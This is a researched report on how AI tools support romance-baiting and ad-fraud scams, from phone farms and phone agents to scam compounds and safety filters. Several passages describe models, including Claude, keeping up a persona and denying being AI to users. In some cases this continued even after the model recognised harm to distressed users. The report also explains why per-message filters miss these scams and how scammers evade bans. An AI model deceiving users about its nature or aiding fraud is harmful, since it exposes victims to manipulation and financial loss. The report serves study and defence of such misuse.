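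Much of that work isn't programming. The operator has to notice that a script has gone wrong, work out whether the app changed or the platform restricted the account, and know what normal use of that platform looks like. An AI assistant can advise on all of this, but only if the operator knows what to ask. A buyer who is content with the scripts and customer support that come with farm software may never have needed to program. AI most likely matters to people who want something the ready-made tools don't do and couldn't previously have written it themselves.

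### Phone agents

A phone agent is an AI system that reads the screen and chooses each action itself, so nobody has to write a script. The MAI-UI Team's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, expresses one step of its work as

(*r*, *a*) = π(*I*, *o*, *h*)

The model receives the user's instruction, a screenshot of the phone, and a history of earlier screenshots and actions. It returns some reasoning and an action, such as a tap at certain coordinates, a swipe or text to type. The software carries out the action and sends the model a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished.

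Told to "refresh the forecast", an agent would look at the weather app, find the button and tap it. It could still recognise the button if the label changed to "Update", and it could close a rating request that covered the button. Either change would stop a fixed script. However, the agent has to consult a model repeatedly, which takes time and money, whereas a finished script costs almost nothing to repeat.

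Researchers usually test phone agents on *AndroidWorld* (2024), a set of 116 tasks in 20 apps, such as adding an expense or moving a file. The tests normally run on simulated phones, and a program checks afterwards whether the phone is in the right state. People complete about 80% of the tasks, and the best agents now complete more. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Minitap that averaged 98.0% over three runs with task details not used during its development. It solved every task at least once and 94% all three times. By 9 November 2026, the public leaderboard listed five systems at 100%, each on a single attempt.

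Researchers have built harder tests because AndroidWorld has become so easy. MobileWorld has 201 tasks, most of which involve more than one app. Other tests use commercial apps on physical phones. These include the MAI-UI Team's MobileWorld-Real, which has more than 400 tasks in over 100 apps, and the test in *HyMobileAgent* (2026), which covers Chinese apps.

| Agent | Test | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Time per task | Source |
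|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitap, final version | AndroidWorld | 98.0% | not given | not given | Favreau and colleagues |
| Minitap, earlier version | 90 AndroidWorld tasks | 79.4% | $1.32 | 281 seconds (median) | Favreau and colleagues |
| ScopeAct | AndroidWorld, extended limits | 96.3% | $0.104 | 98 seconds | Zhang |
| Six competing agents | AndroidWorld, extended limits | over 80% | $0.396–0.863 | 175–464 seconds | Zhang |
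| Qwen-UI-Agent | MobileWorld | 82.1% | not given | not given | *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | MobileWorld-Real (physical phones) | 92.2% | not given | not given | *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* |
| HyMobileAgent | HyMobileWorld (physical phones) | 42.0% | not given | not given | *HyMobileAgent* |

ScopeAct is cheap to run because it calls its large model only about five times per task. The large model divides the task into smaller goals. A cheaper model then picks actions one at a time from a list. The program builds this list mostly from the accessibility tree, the same data that Auto.js uses. If the cheaper model gets stuck or reaches 12 actions on one goal, the large model steps in. The 96.3% figure comes from runs of up to half an hour and 100 actions. When Zhang applied AndroidWorld's much tighter official limit on actions, it fell to 81.0%.

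At ten cents per task, an agent is affordable for occasional use but expensive to run across a farm. HUMAN's price list for a farm of 25 rented phones includes $500 a month for general AI use. Spending all of that on an agent as cheap as ScopeAct would buy about 4,800 tasks a month, or six a day on each phone. That might be enough to keep some accounts active. Running the agent around the clock on one phone, at 98 seconds per task, would cost about $92 a day. An operator therefore has good reason to use scripts for routine work and save an agent for screens where a script fails.

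Agents also struggle with some of the things that break scripts. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, interrupted 16 models with unexpected windows, alerts and jumps to other apps. The interruptions cut the share of tasks completed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model tested, from 74.2% to 64.8%, while people stayed at 94.1%. Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, tested eight open-source agents with pop-ups, delays and altered fonts, colours and layouts, and success fell by 13 to 36 percentage points. Changes to the screen's appearance lowered success most consistently. Many agents tapped where a button would normally have been, missed, and tapped the same place again. Both teams tested weaker agents than those at the top of the AndroidWorld leaderboard, so the newest systems may cope better.

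The results on physical phones are harder to reconcile. Qwen-UI-Agent's 92.2% and HyMobileAgent's 42.0% come from different tests, and each team designed its own. Alibaba's team also trained its agent on the same collection of more than 100 real phones that it used for evaluation. But general-purpose models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also scored about 85% on that test, so a high score didn't depend on Alibaba's training. HyMobileAgent scored 82.6% on AndroidWorld, which uses simulated phones, but much lower on real ones, so success in simulation may not carry over.

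These tests don't include platforms that try to shut accounts down, which are a major obstacle for scammers. AndroidWorld uses apps such as calendars and expense trackers, which have no need to block automation. Qwen-UI-Agent works in real commercial apps, but its designers have it hand over to a person for logins and payments. Phone agents can clearly operate ordinary apps well enough to be useful on a farm, but it is unknown how long accounts they control would survive on a dating app. Elizen and colleagues don't describe anyone using an agent this way.

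### The Fengwo TV boxes

In the same week as the FunFoneFarm report, the security company Bitsight described a large fleet of Android devices that does use image recognition while it works. The devices are cheap TV boxes in the homes of people who bought them to stream films. Falé reports in *The Fuyao Enterprise* that they come with apps from the Fengwo Group, a Chinese company, already installed. The apps send each box to websites to click on ads and make it identify itself as a phone, because advertisers pay more for clicks from phones. Fengwo runs the websites and collects the advertising money. The boxes click on the ads out of sight, mostly while the television is off. When the television is on, they usually serve as residential proxies.

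Falé discovered the scheme after registering an expired web address that the boxes still reported to. In one day, about 38,000 apparently separate devices contacted it. Some boxes may have been counted more than once under different identities, but only older models of one brand used the address, so the real total could well be higher. Fengwo advertises 120,000 "AI digital humans". Krebs on Security's *Read This Before You Buy That TV Streaming Stick* (2026) reports that Bitsight suspects the claim may be a marketing story or a cover for the fleet.

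Bitsight writes that the software "fuses three vision and reasoning systems". The first is the accessibility data that farm scripts use. The second is a small image-recognition model that Fengwo trained to spot 12 kinds of object on a web page, including ads, buttons and search boxes. The third reads text from the image. Together they let a box find an ad even when the accessibility data doesn't help, which gets round the browser problem that Elizen and colleagues describe. "Reasoning" overstates what the three systems do, because they identify what is on the page but don't plan a task as a phone agent does. Fengwo's developers had written code that would let GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, decide where to click and go next, but Falé found that nothing in the software used that code.

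Fengwo's staff do the planning in scripts, which they build from coloured blocks in a version of Blockly, a Google tool used in many programming courses for children. A worker drags blocks into order, the editor turns them into JavaScript, and Fengwo's servers send the result to the boxes. Krebs on Security writes that staff build the fake websites this way, but Falé describes them building the clicking routines. Falé also found a note in which a Fengwo developer explained that this way the company needs only a few highly skilled people to make the templates, and much less skilled people can do the rest.

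That note is relevant to HUMAN's claim about skill, because Fengwo lowered the skill that most of its workers needed with a visual editor, not an AI assistant. It still needed experts. Of the roughly 166 script modules that Falé collected, about 109 worked for only one website, so somebody had to prepare new ones whenever the company added a site. An AI assistant could do much of that work today, but Falé saw AI mainly improving a process that Fengwo had already built. He suggests that this is typical of experienced criminals, even if AI lowers the barrier for some newcomers.

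### Why an ad is easier than a person

Ad clicking suits automation unusually well. The software only has to find an ad and click it. Fengwo also runs at least 144 of the websites its boxes visit, so it can design pages that its software reads easily. If a box misses an ad, the company loses a few cents and the box moves on to the next one. No person is watching for odd choices, although advertising networks do look for automated clicks.

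Simple tools also make more financial sense. Falé assumes that each box makes ten clicks a day at ten cents each and earns another 25 cents from ads that it only displays. That comes to $1.25 a box, or about $47,500 a day for 38,000 boxes, before the advertising networks reject any clicks. On these assumptions, a phone agent would be a poor choice for this work, because at ScopeAct's price of about ten cents per task, it would cost as much as the click earned. Fengwo's image-recognition model runs on the box itself, so the owner pays for the processor and electricity.

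Ten cents is negligible beside what one victim can lose in a relationship scam, so the operator can afford a far more capable model. But the task is much harder. A victim can ask about anything, bring up something from two weeks earlier or want a video call, so no one can write a module for every case in advance, and one wrong answer can waste all the earlier work.

Operating the phone is still the easy part of such a scam. A script can open a conversation, paste in a reply and press "Send" as easily as it can press "Refresh". The reply itself has to come from either a chatbot or a chatter, a person who writes to victims under a false identity.

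## How AI talks to victims by text

Someone who writes to a romance-baiting victim has to keep a false life story consistent for weeks. They need to write naturally in the victim's language, remember details the victim has shared, such as a daughter's exam, reply at hours that fit the story, and sometimes start the conversation themselves. They also have to lead up to a request for money without making it obvious.

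LLMs write fluently in many languages and can keep up a persona and a sympathetic tone for as long as the conversation lasts. The models feel no sympathy, but victims have only the text to judge by. Gressel and colleagues attribute the sympathetic tone to the fiction, dialogue and supportive exchanges in the models' training text.

Keeping a conversation going over time is harder for a model. It produces text only when a program sends it input, so on its own it can't resume a conversation after a silence or tell that a night has passed. It can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a long relationship may have to be summarized in notes. Ordinary software can fill these gaps by storing the notes, tracking the time and controlling when the model runs.

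A text model can't appear on a video call. The large AI companies also train their models to admit that they are AI, so a scammer has to overcome that training.

Not every scam has all these requirements. "Lisa", who sent HUMAN's researchers an affiliate link after a friendly chat, needed far less than a scammer who spends two months on one victim. The requirements also depend on whether the AI drafts replies for a person, sorts new contacts or runs the whole exchange.

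### Drafting replies for a person

In the simplest arrangement, a human scammer runs the conversation, pasting a message into an AI tool, asking for a translation or a reply, and sending the result. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025), an account of the company's first published ban for this kind of fraud, reports that users who appeared to be in Cambodia were translating and generating short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English.

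Eight months later, OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) described much the same pattern across networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of the scammers' requests were for simple tasks such as translation, but one operation had ChatGPT write biographies for fake investment experts. Its workers then pasted in what appeared to be targets' messages and asked for replies in the experts' voices.

Another operation invited people to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen members were discussing investments. One member played the expert, and the others played investors with varying confidence and experience. The scammers had written every part and translated the whole discussion from Chinese at once. An OpenAI investigator received one of the invitations and watched the discussion.

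Some developers package this help for scammers. Anthropic (2025) reported that a Telegram bot marketed for romance scams had more than 10,000 monthly users. The bot offered several companies' models and advertised Anthropic's Claude as the "high EQ model", meaning that it writes with emotional intelligence. It could also improve profile pictures and suggest replies for different stages of a scam. The user count is evidence of demand for the tool, but it doesn't measure how many people its users defrauded.

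Scammers were still using AI to draft messages in 2026. Three days after the FunFoneFarm report, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described a network, probably based around the Cambodian town of Poipet, that used ChatGPT to support dating personas and to write and translate messages to targets. WhatsApp had supplied the lead. The scammers' messages suggested that they had been in contact with hundreds of targets and that some had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses.

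When AI only drafts messages, it removes the language barrier and speeds up the writing. A person still has to read each message, choose a reply and send it, so the number of victims depends on how many hours people work. Elizen and colleagues warn of an operation in which one operator keeps hundreds of conversations going, which drafting alone can't make possible.

### Sorting early leads

Most people who answer a scammer's first message will never pay, and talking to them takes time. Elizen and colleagues found dating chatbots on sale that are meant to screen these people out, but the evidence for this is screenshots of the products. The researchers don't report trying one on a dating app or measuring how well it picks out likely victims.

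Sorting still suits a chatbot. The conversations are short and the questions predictable, so the bot needs little memory. Mistakes also matter little, because if the bot puts off a stranger on the first day, the scammer has wasted only a few messages.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam that the company named "Date Bait". Scammers, very probably in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating and escort agency on social media to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisement led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked what type of woman and relationship the man wanted, then sent him to Telegram.

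There, some replies were automated and others came from human workers using ChatGPT. Once the target seemed to trust the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to pay for a series of invented tasks. The mentor used ChatGPT to write and translate the messages. The scammers also used ChatGPT to produce daily reports listing how much they hoped to take from each target in a final payment, which they called the "kill".

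The chatbot's task was fairly easy. The men had already shown interest by clicking on the advertisement, and the bot only had to pass as an agency's receptionist, whom people expect to answer at once and ask standard questions, rather than as a woman falling in love. OpenAI thought that targeted advertising was a key driver of engagement, so the AI may have contributed less to the operation's reach than its automation suggests. OpenAI estimated from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT that the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month.

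### Running the whole exchange

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the best-documented case of AI holding entire conversations. An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of their users, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, an average of no more than 94 per person, or roughly seven a day.

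The apps showed about one real person for every three AI personas. The real people were gig workers who took live video calls and followed users back on social media to make the service seem genuine. A smaller AI model from another company suggested three replies to each message, and the worker tapped one.

Elizen and colleagues write that a single bot can sustain "hundreds of simultaneous conversations in any language", but their only evidence is products advertised as doing this. Anthropic's figures are much better evidence that AI can work on that scale, because they come from its own records of what its model wrote.

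However, the AI's job was easier than in romance-baiting because the studio made money from the chats themselves. Users had a limited number of messages and matches and had to buy coins in the app to get more. Claude had to keep users chatting, but it didn't have to persuade them to move their savings to a fake investment platform. Anthropic doesn't report how much users spent.

The studio also did not need a phone farm. It owned the dating apps, so it could create as many profiles as it liked without buying phones or verification codes or warming up accounts. The case shows that AI can supply the conversation, but it is not evidence that anyone has connected such a system to a phone farm like the one HUMAN took apart.

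### The seven-day experiment

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could build trust as well as a person during the Line stage of romance-baiting. They recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university community and related networks. Four took part in a pilot. The other 32 enrolled in the main study, and 22 finished it. Those 22 were 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries, and most had a university degree.

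The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days and had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each. Calls, pictures and links were not allowed, and the conversations stayed platonic. The participants did not know that one partner was a person and the other was an AI. The university's ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers explained it afterwards.

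Both partners had similar personas and followed a seven-day agenda based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, with topics that became more personal over the week. The human partners worked at the university and had received six hours of training. The AI partner used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o mainly for summaries and planning. Other software handled its memory, timing and style.

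On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. This simulated a scammer getting a victim to install a fake investment platform. The participants then filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted and felt connected to each partner. The researchers averaged the answers into an overall trust score.

Overall trust was higher for the AI (*p* = 0.007). If people trusted the two kinds of partner equally, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about seven times in a thousand. The AI also scored higher on emotional trust (*p* = 0.004) and connection (*p* = 0.020). Its leads on reliability (*p* = 0.076) and trust in the online setting (*p* = 0.085) were smaller and could more easily be due to chance.

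When the partners asked the 22 participants to install an app, about ten (46%) did so for the AI and about four (18%) for the human. The participants had also sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages. One said chatting with it was "almost addictive".

A few participants briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI, usually because it seemed to know so much. One asked it directly and accepted its denial. The AI also made obvious mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name, but participants accepted its casual excuses.

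After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues put this down mostly to hindsight, since people reinterpret small oddities once they know the answer. But guessing would have given about 11 correct answers, so the two partners must have differed in noticeable ways. The participants had no particular reason to look for those differences during the week. A real victim would have a harder task because there is no human partner to compare with.

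### How solid the result is

The trust result is stronger than the app result. The researchers compared the partners on five scores, which makes it more likely that at least one difference would appear by chance. A common correction lowers the significance threshold for each score from 0.05 to 0.01, and the differences in overall trust and emotional trust remain significant.

Gressel and colleagues call the difference in app installations significant but give no *p*-value for it. Each participant had both an AI and a human partner, so the comparison depends on those who installed only one partner's app. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people installed only the AI's and nobody installed only the human's. McNemar's exact test for paired answers then gives a *p*-value of about 0.03. If only three of the four installed both, it rises to 0.07, and if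 none did, to 0.18. The difference is therefore significant at the usual 0.05 level only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's.

The two apps also differed. The human partner recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Some participants may simply have found the productivity app more useful.

The human partners were university staff with two days of training, not scammers. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and, in scam compounds, a desperate motive to succeed. The AI earned more trust than the staff did, but an experienced scammer might have done better. The experiment also can't separate the effect of what the AI wrote from the effect of how much attention it gave. Its software was built to reply within minutes and to restart conversations that had gone quiet, while the staff were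 exchanging messages as part of their jobs. The distinction hardly matters to a scammer, since AI also provides constant attention.

The researchers argue that their educated, digitally literate volunteers were probably harder to fool than typical victims. But both partners introduced themselves as part of the university study team, so participants had reason to be less guarded than usual when asked to install an app. That makes 46% a poor estimate of how many people would install an app for a stranger, though it doesn't explain the AI's lead, because it was true of both partners.

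The participants also had to keep chatting every day, whereas a dating-app user can stop replying at any time. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out for lack of time or interest, and a scammer would lose people like them early. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending money. We learn little from the experiment about whether an AI could win someone's attention or take their savings.

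The experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which have long been superseded by more capable models, so an AI partner built today might do better.

### Later experiments on persuasion

The closest newer evidence comes from persuasion experiments, which are much larger but involve no romance or deception of this kind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In one, people discussed a British policy question by text, typically for about 14 minutes. AI shifted their opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had researched the subjects and could win up to £1,000. In another, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

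The donation result partly fills a gap in the WhatsApp experiment, because it shows that AI can persuade people to give money. But they gave to a well-known charity, which takes much less trust than making an investment recommended by an online acquaintance.

The opinion experiments also suggest a limit on AI's advantage in scams. The AI wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. A romance scammer's AI faces similar limits, because sending 300 words in a second would reveal that the supposed girlfriend is a machine. Within those limits, it would still match some of the world's best debaters, at least at arguing about policy, and few scam operations can hire anyone that persuasive.

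*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a November experiment on factual questions in which AI persuaders succeeded in 83% of trials and human persuaders in 65%. Like the WhatsApp result, this gap favors AI, but the experiment again did not involve a relationship that lasts for days.

### Why safety filters missed the scam

AI companies could try to stop this misuse by having the model disclose that it is an AI, or by using a filter to detect scam conversations. Gressel and colleagues tested both safeguards.

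For the first, they gave their scam persona to GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 and asked each model whether it was an AI, using five ordinary phrasings 20 times each. The persona included an instruction to deny it, and the models did so in all 300 answers. This weakness seems to have outlasted those models. The personas in the April 2026 dating apps had similar instructions, and Anthropic found that Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange it sampled. In a few cases, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning but still kept up the pretence in its replies.

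For the second test, the researchers chose three filters that developers can add to their own products: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They could not ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues. Each covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and stopped before the scammer asked for money. Three experts on these scams checked 40% of the dialogues for realism. For comparison, GPT-4.1 also wrote dialogues for tax scams and online-shopping scams, as well as ordinary chats.

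The filters checked each message separately, and a single alert flagged the whole dialogue. The table shows the share of dialogues each tool flagged.

| Type of dialogue | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation API | Google Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

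Gressel and colleagues report a detection rate of 0.0% for romance-baiting, even though OpenAI's tool flagged 47 scam dialogues. When they read the flagged messages, they found that every alert was a mistake, unrelated to the scam. OpenAI's tool, for example, had classified a friendly remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

The zero detection rate for romance-baiting is more informative for Llama Guard 3 than for OpenAI's and Google's filters. Llama Guard 3 has categories that cover fraud, and it caught most of the other scams. OpenAI's and Google's filters look mainly for abusive or harmful language, so they are unlikely to catch a polite fraudster, and they also missed all the tax and shopping scams.

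The filter failed because the individual messages contained no signs of a scam. A tax scam contains a threat and a demand for payment, often in the same message. In the first weeks of romance-baiting, the scammer asks about the victim's day, remembers their birthday and mentions a good month in the markets. A sincere partner could send any of these messages. The warning signs are in the sequence, such as intimacy that grows unusually fast followed by talk of investing, and a filter that reads one message at a time can't detect them.

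Anthropic had the same problem with the dating apps. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion product, and neither the deception nor the charges were visible in any exchange. Blocking every affectionate persona would also shut down legitimate companion apps and interactive fiction.

Gressel and colleagues propose software that follows the whole conversation. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that this is difficult. It used 11,573 conversations, reconstructed from reports to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, to test whether AI systems could judge, turn by turn, if the scammer was about to make the final move, such as a demand for payment. Small models trained for the task did substantially better than general LLMs that were not. Even strong LLMs were only moderately good at predicting what the scammer would do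 next.

Every conversation in that collection came from a scam report, so the study can't show how often such a system would wrongly flag an innocent couple. False alarms would be a serious problem on a dating app, where most people who grow close quickly are presumably sincere.

Long conversations are also harder to monitor, because a detector that rereads weeks of chat after every message needs a lot of computing power. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a detector that keeps a running summary instead. Gressel and colleagues' AI partner used much the same technique to keep track of its conversations, so the technique can help both to sustain a long deception and to detect one.

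### Account bans

AI companies have caught scammers by investigating accounts and networks as well as by filtering messages. They banned the accounts behind every operation described above that used their models directly, and often passed information to other companies and the authorities. Investigators can find evidence that a message filter can't detect, such as hundreds of linked accounts or a staff report that lists victims by expected payment.

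The published totals don't show how common romance scams are. OpenAI (2025) said in October that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, but these included propaganda and hacking operations. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million accounts banned in the second half of 2025 for violations of every kind. Account totals are also a poor measure of the number of offenders. The dating-app studio reached Claude through resellers and many throwaway accounts, so stopping a single operation can add many bans to the total.

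OpenAI writes that large scam centres often respond to bans by starting again with slightly different behaviour. Some had begun asking ChatGPT to remove features of its writing that readers associate with AI. Each AI company can see only how its own models are used, and none can see what a scammer does with a downloadable model on their own computer.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to carry them out. The estimate probably misses more of the harmful use than of the protective use. Someone who pastes in a suspicious message and asks whether it is a scam is easy to recognise, but a scammer who asks for a warm reply in Spanish looks like any other person who wants help with a message.

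## Whether AI is replacing workers in scam compounds

Much romance-baiting comes from scam compounds, guarded sites where workers run online scams. Most known compounds are in Southeast Asia. Many of the workers answered an advertisement for an ordinary job abroad and found on arrival that they couldn't leave. The UN Human Rights Office has collected survivors' accounts of torture and sexual abuse (The Online Citizen, *UN report details grave abuses against people trafficked into scam centres*, 2026). Since the work is largely writing to scam victims, software that writes well could in principle take over most of the jobs.

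Santos argues that AI is already replacing workers in scam compounds. Large scams used to need people who could keep up believable conversations for weeks, in several languages and time zones. Santos writes that one bot can now hold hundreds of conversations around the clock, so "an operation no longer needs rooms full of coerced workers". The start-up budget HUMAN gives for a scam lists chatters as optional. Santos warns that a scam without a workforce can grow faster and is harder to see, and does not present the change as good news for trafficked people.

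HUMAN put this passage under the heading "AI Priced Out the Sweatshop", which implies that the change is complete, but the passage predicts only that the cheapest operations "may eventually" need very few people. HUMAN also doesn't specify which operations are doing without workers. A newcomer might start a scam with a chatbot and no staff while the existing compounds keep everyone they hold. HUMAN published no evidence from inside a compound.

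### How a compound divides the work

The interviews by Gressel and colleagues do provide such evidence. They spoke to 145 insiders, of whom 115 were low-level scammers and 30 were more senior or specialised people, including team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists.

The researchers mapped in detail one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. Trafficking victims sketched its floor plans, and people from its human resources department confirmed the staffing. About 260 of the staff (87%) did Hook and Line work. The other 40 or so ran the division, took scam victims through the Sinker, laundered the money and looked after the technology.

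Much of the Hook and Line work followed a script. A Malaysian survivor of another operation described copying and pasting prepared dialogue, after training in how to give the target "emotional value". Scripted text should be the easiest work for a language model, so the 87% is a reasonable upper limit on the share of jobs in that division that chatbots could take over. Gressel and colleagues apply the figure to scam labour in general in their abstract, but they measured it in one place. The division of labour is better established, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic hand-overs between staff.

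### AI in the workers' hands

Starting in late 2024, the researchers also asked 34 insiders about AI in interviews. All 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily operations. Managers, fearing surveillance by the Chinese government, had told staff to avoid Chinese models.

Workers used ChatGPT mainly to polish drafts (for example, to sound like an upper-class professional), to translate, and to draft replies from the chat history. Gressel and colleagues class these uses as routine, meaning at least 75% of the interviewees reported them.

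Automation was much rarer. Fewer than 35% of the interviewees (at most 11 people) described pilot projects, such as generating varied opening messages or sharing a library of successful prompts. Some tested whether one worker could use AI to answer several victims at once. Workers in compounds already handle dozens of chats at a time, and such tools could increase that number.

Gressel and colleagues saw reports of AI automating the Hook, and in the last year of their research they saw more automation of the early Line. Nobody told them of an operation that had automated the whole Line, let alone the whole scam. Ling Li, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that AI was already writing and sending the first messages in some centres and might eventually take over the later steps.

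These interviews ended in 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. More recent evidence comes from software used in the compounds. Eric Huber, who leads work on criminal adversaries at TD Bank, demonstrated several of these products in August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026) describes a translator for workers who speak only one or two languages, and a tool that generates replies based on the victim's profile and the scammer's false persona. Another product, similar to a sales team's customer database, tracks how far along each victim is and sets a daily target for contacts. Workers who miss the target face punishment.

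Huber said these tools "help some poor person do the scamming" by producing the most effective responses, and emphasised that they don't automate the scam. *AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana* (Seals, 2026) covers a different part of the same talk, about kits that forge identity documents and selfies. Those kits get an account past an identity check but don't take over any of the conversation.

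C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, found software that goes a little further than what Huber described. Working with the Associated Press, it interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines and analysed the source code of two sets of tools they used. One translates more than 100 languages. The other collects messages from 15 platforms in one place and can generate replies automatically. It also lets a scammer pass a victim to a colleague, which is useful only to an operation with several people. The code doesn't show how often compounds let automatic replies run without a person checking them, or for how many days of a relationship.

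### Why people still write to victims

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to further automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a model. The researchers give no figures for either cost.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) published a global report on trafficking on 30 November 2026. According to UN News' *Digital tools fuel a new era of human trafficking, UN report reveals* (2026), some groups that run compounds now use specialised trafficking networks to find workers, and investigators have documented recruitment fees of $500 to $7,000 per person. HUMAN budgets $500 a month for AI, so by a rough comparison, the fee for one recruit would pay for one to 14 months of it. The compound would also have to spend money on food, beds and guards.

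If $500 of AI can do at least one worker's job for a month, which nobody has shown, this makes the insiders' explanation look doubtful for new recruits. The explanation is more convincing for people already held in a compound, because the compound has paid their recruitment fees and recovers some of their upkeep by charging inflated prices for amenities. One insider was billed for "breathing seaside air". The debt also helps trap workers, so a compound may have reasons to keep them that have little to do with how well a chatbot writes.

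Writing quality is probably no longer the main obstacle, since an AI partner earned more trust than university staff in the researchers' week-long experiment. Managers reserve the Sinker, the final stage of the scam, for their most skilled people because one error there can waste weeks of preparation. These workers have to notice hesitation, improvise when a victim resists, and manage the fake platform and the movement of money. Gressel and colleagues expect this stage to stay with humans even if AI takes over the rest.

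They nevertheless describe full automation as inevitable for the conversations that come before it. They argue that syndicates will copy rivals whose profits rise, that model access is getting cheaper, and that police pressure will make it harder to maintain large groups of captive workers. This reasoning about incentives is sensible, but it doesn't establish how soon a compound would act on them. Compounds can also respond to raids by moving their workers, and UN investigators report that many have.

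### The UN's evidence on the workforce

On 28 July 2026, the day HUMAN published its warning, the UN's International Organization for Migration (IOM) said that trafficking into scam centres was rising sharply. As many as 300,000 people work in them in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, according to The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026). The IOM's director general, Amy Pope, estimated that traffickers had taken people from more than 80 countries. She expected the problem to keep growing unless the world took it more seriously, according to UN News' *Forced online scams* (2026).

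The 300,000 figure isn't evidence that the workforce is growing, though growth would be hard to reconcile with the idea that compounds no longer need workers. The UN Human Rights Office had already estimated at least 300,000 people in February, according to JURIST's *UN calls human trafficking for cyber-scam operations a ‘wicked problem’*. UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime and justice research institute, cited the same February report for its own workforce estimate in September. The same number has been repeated all year, and none of these organisations gives a comparable count from before AI tools became common.

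The accounts also disagree about who the 300,000 are. JURIST writes that all of them are forced to work. The Straits Times gives 300,000 as the total workforce and says that the IOM puts the number trafficked in the tens of thousands. Associated Press' *Criminal gangs luring hundreds of thousands of people to work* (2026), which covers the same IOM alert, puts the number trafficked in the hundreds of thousands. Because these estimates differ so widely, AI could have displaced tens of thousands of workers without anyone seeing it in the totals.

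The Associated Press reports that the IOM's caseload is also growing. Between 2022 and 2025, the agency helped more than 3,500 people from 39 countries who were forced into crime in Southeast Asia. The caseload may be growing because traffickers are taking more people, because police are freeing more of them, or because more survivors know where to get help. It also leaves out victims nobody finds, and corrupt officials shield scam operations from detection, according to ICAT (2026), a group of international agencies that coordinates work against trafficking.

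According to the Associated Press article *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026), which covers UNODC's July report on organised crime in Southeast Asia, criminals responded to police raids on industrial-sized centres by moving to other parts of the world or carrying on at smaller sites such as villas. Seong Jae Shin of UNODC said that the raids had wrecked the centres without ending any of the scams. Compounds would also shrink if AI were replacing workers, but the raids are enough to explain the change. The UNODC report also describes criminals using AI translation to target people in many languages at once, which fits the interviews and Huber's account.

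The November report on trafficking is useful because it covers several years. Authorities detected 13% more adult male victims in 2024 than in 2022, and 62% more than in 2019. UNODC links the increase particularly to forced labour and other purposes, including online scams. Part of the increase may reflect better policing, since trafficking convictions also rose by 24% between 2022 and 2024. The bigger problem is that the data stop in 2024, when language models became the central writing tool in the compounds, according to Gressel and colleagues. The data therefore describe a workforce that was only starting to use AI.

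The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026) reported in February that AI was not yet reducing the number of people trafficked into Southeast Asia. This is the most direct statement on the question. It is an observer's impression rather than a measurement, but it agrees with what the IOM sees.

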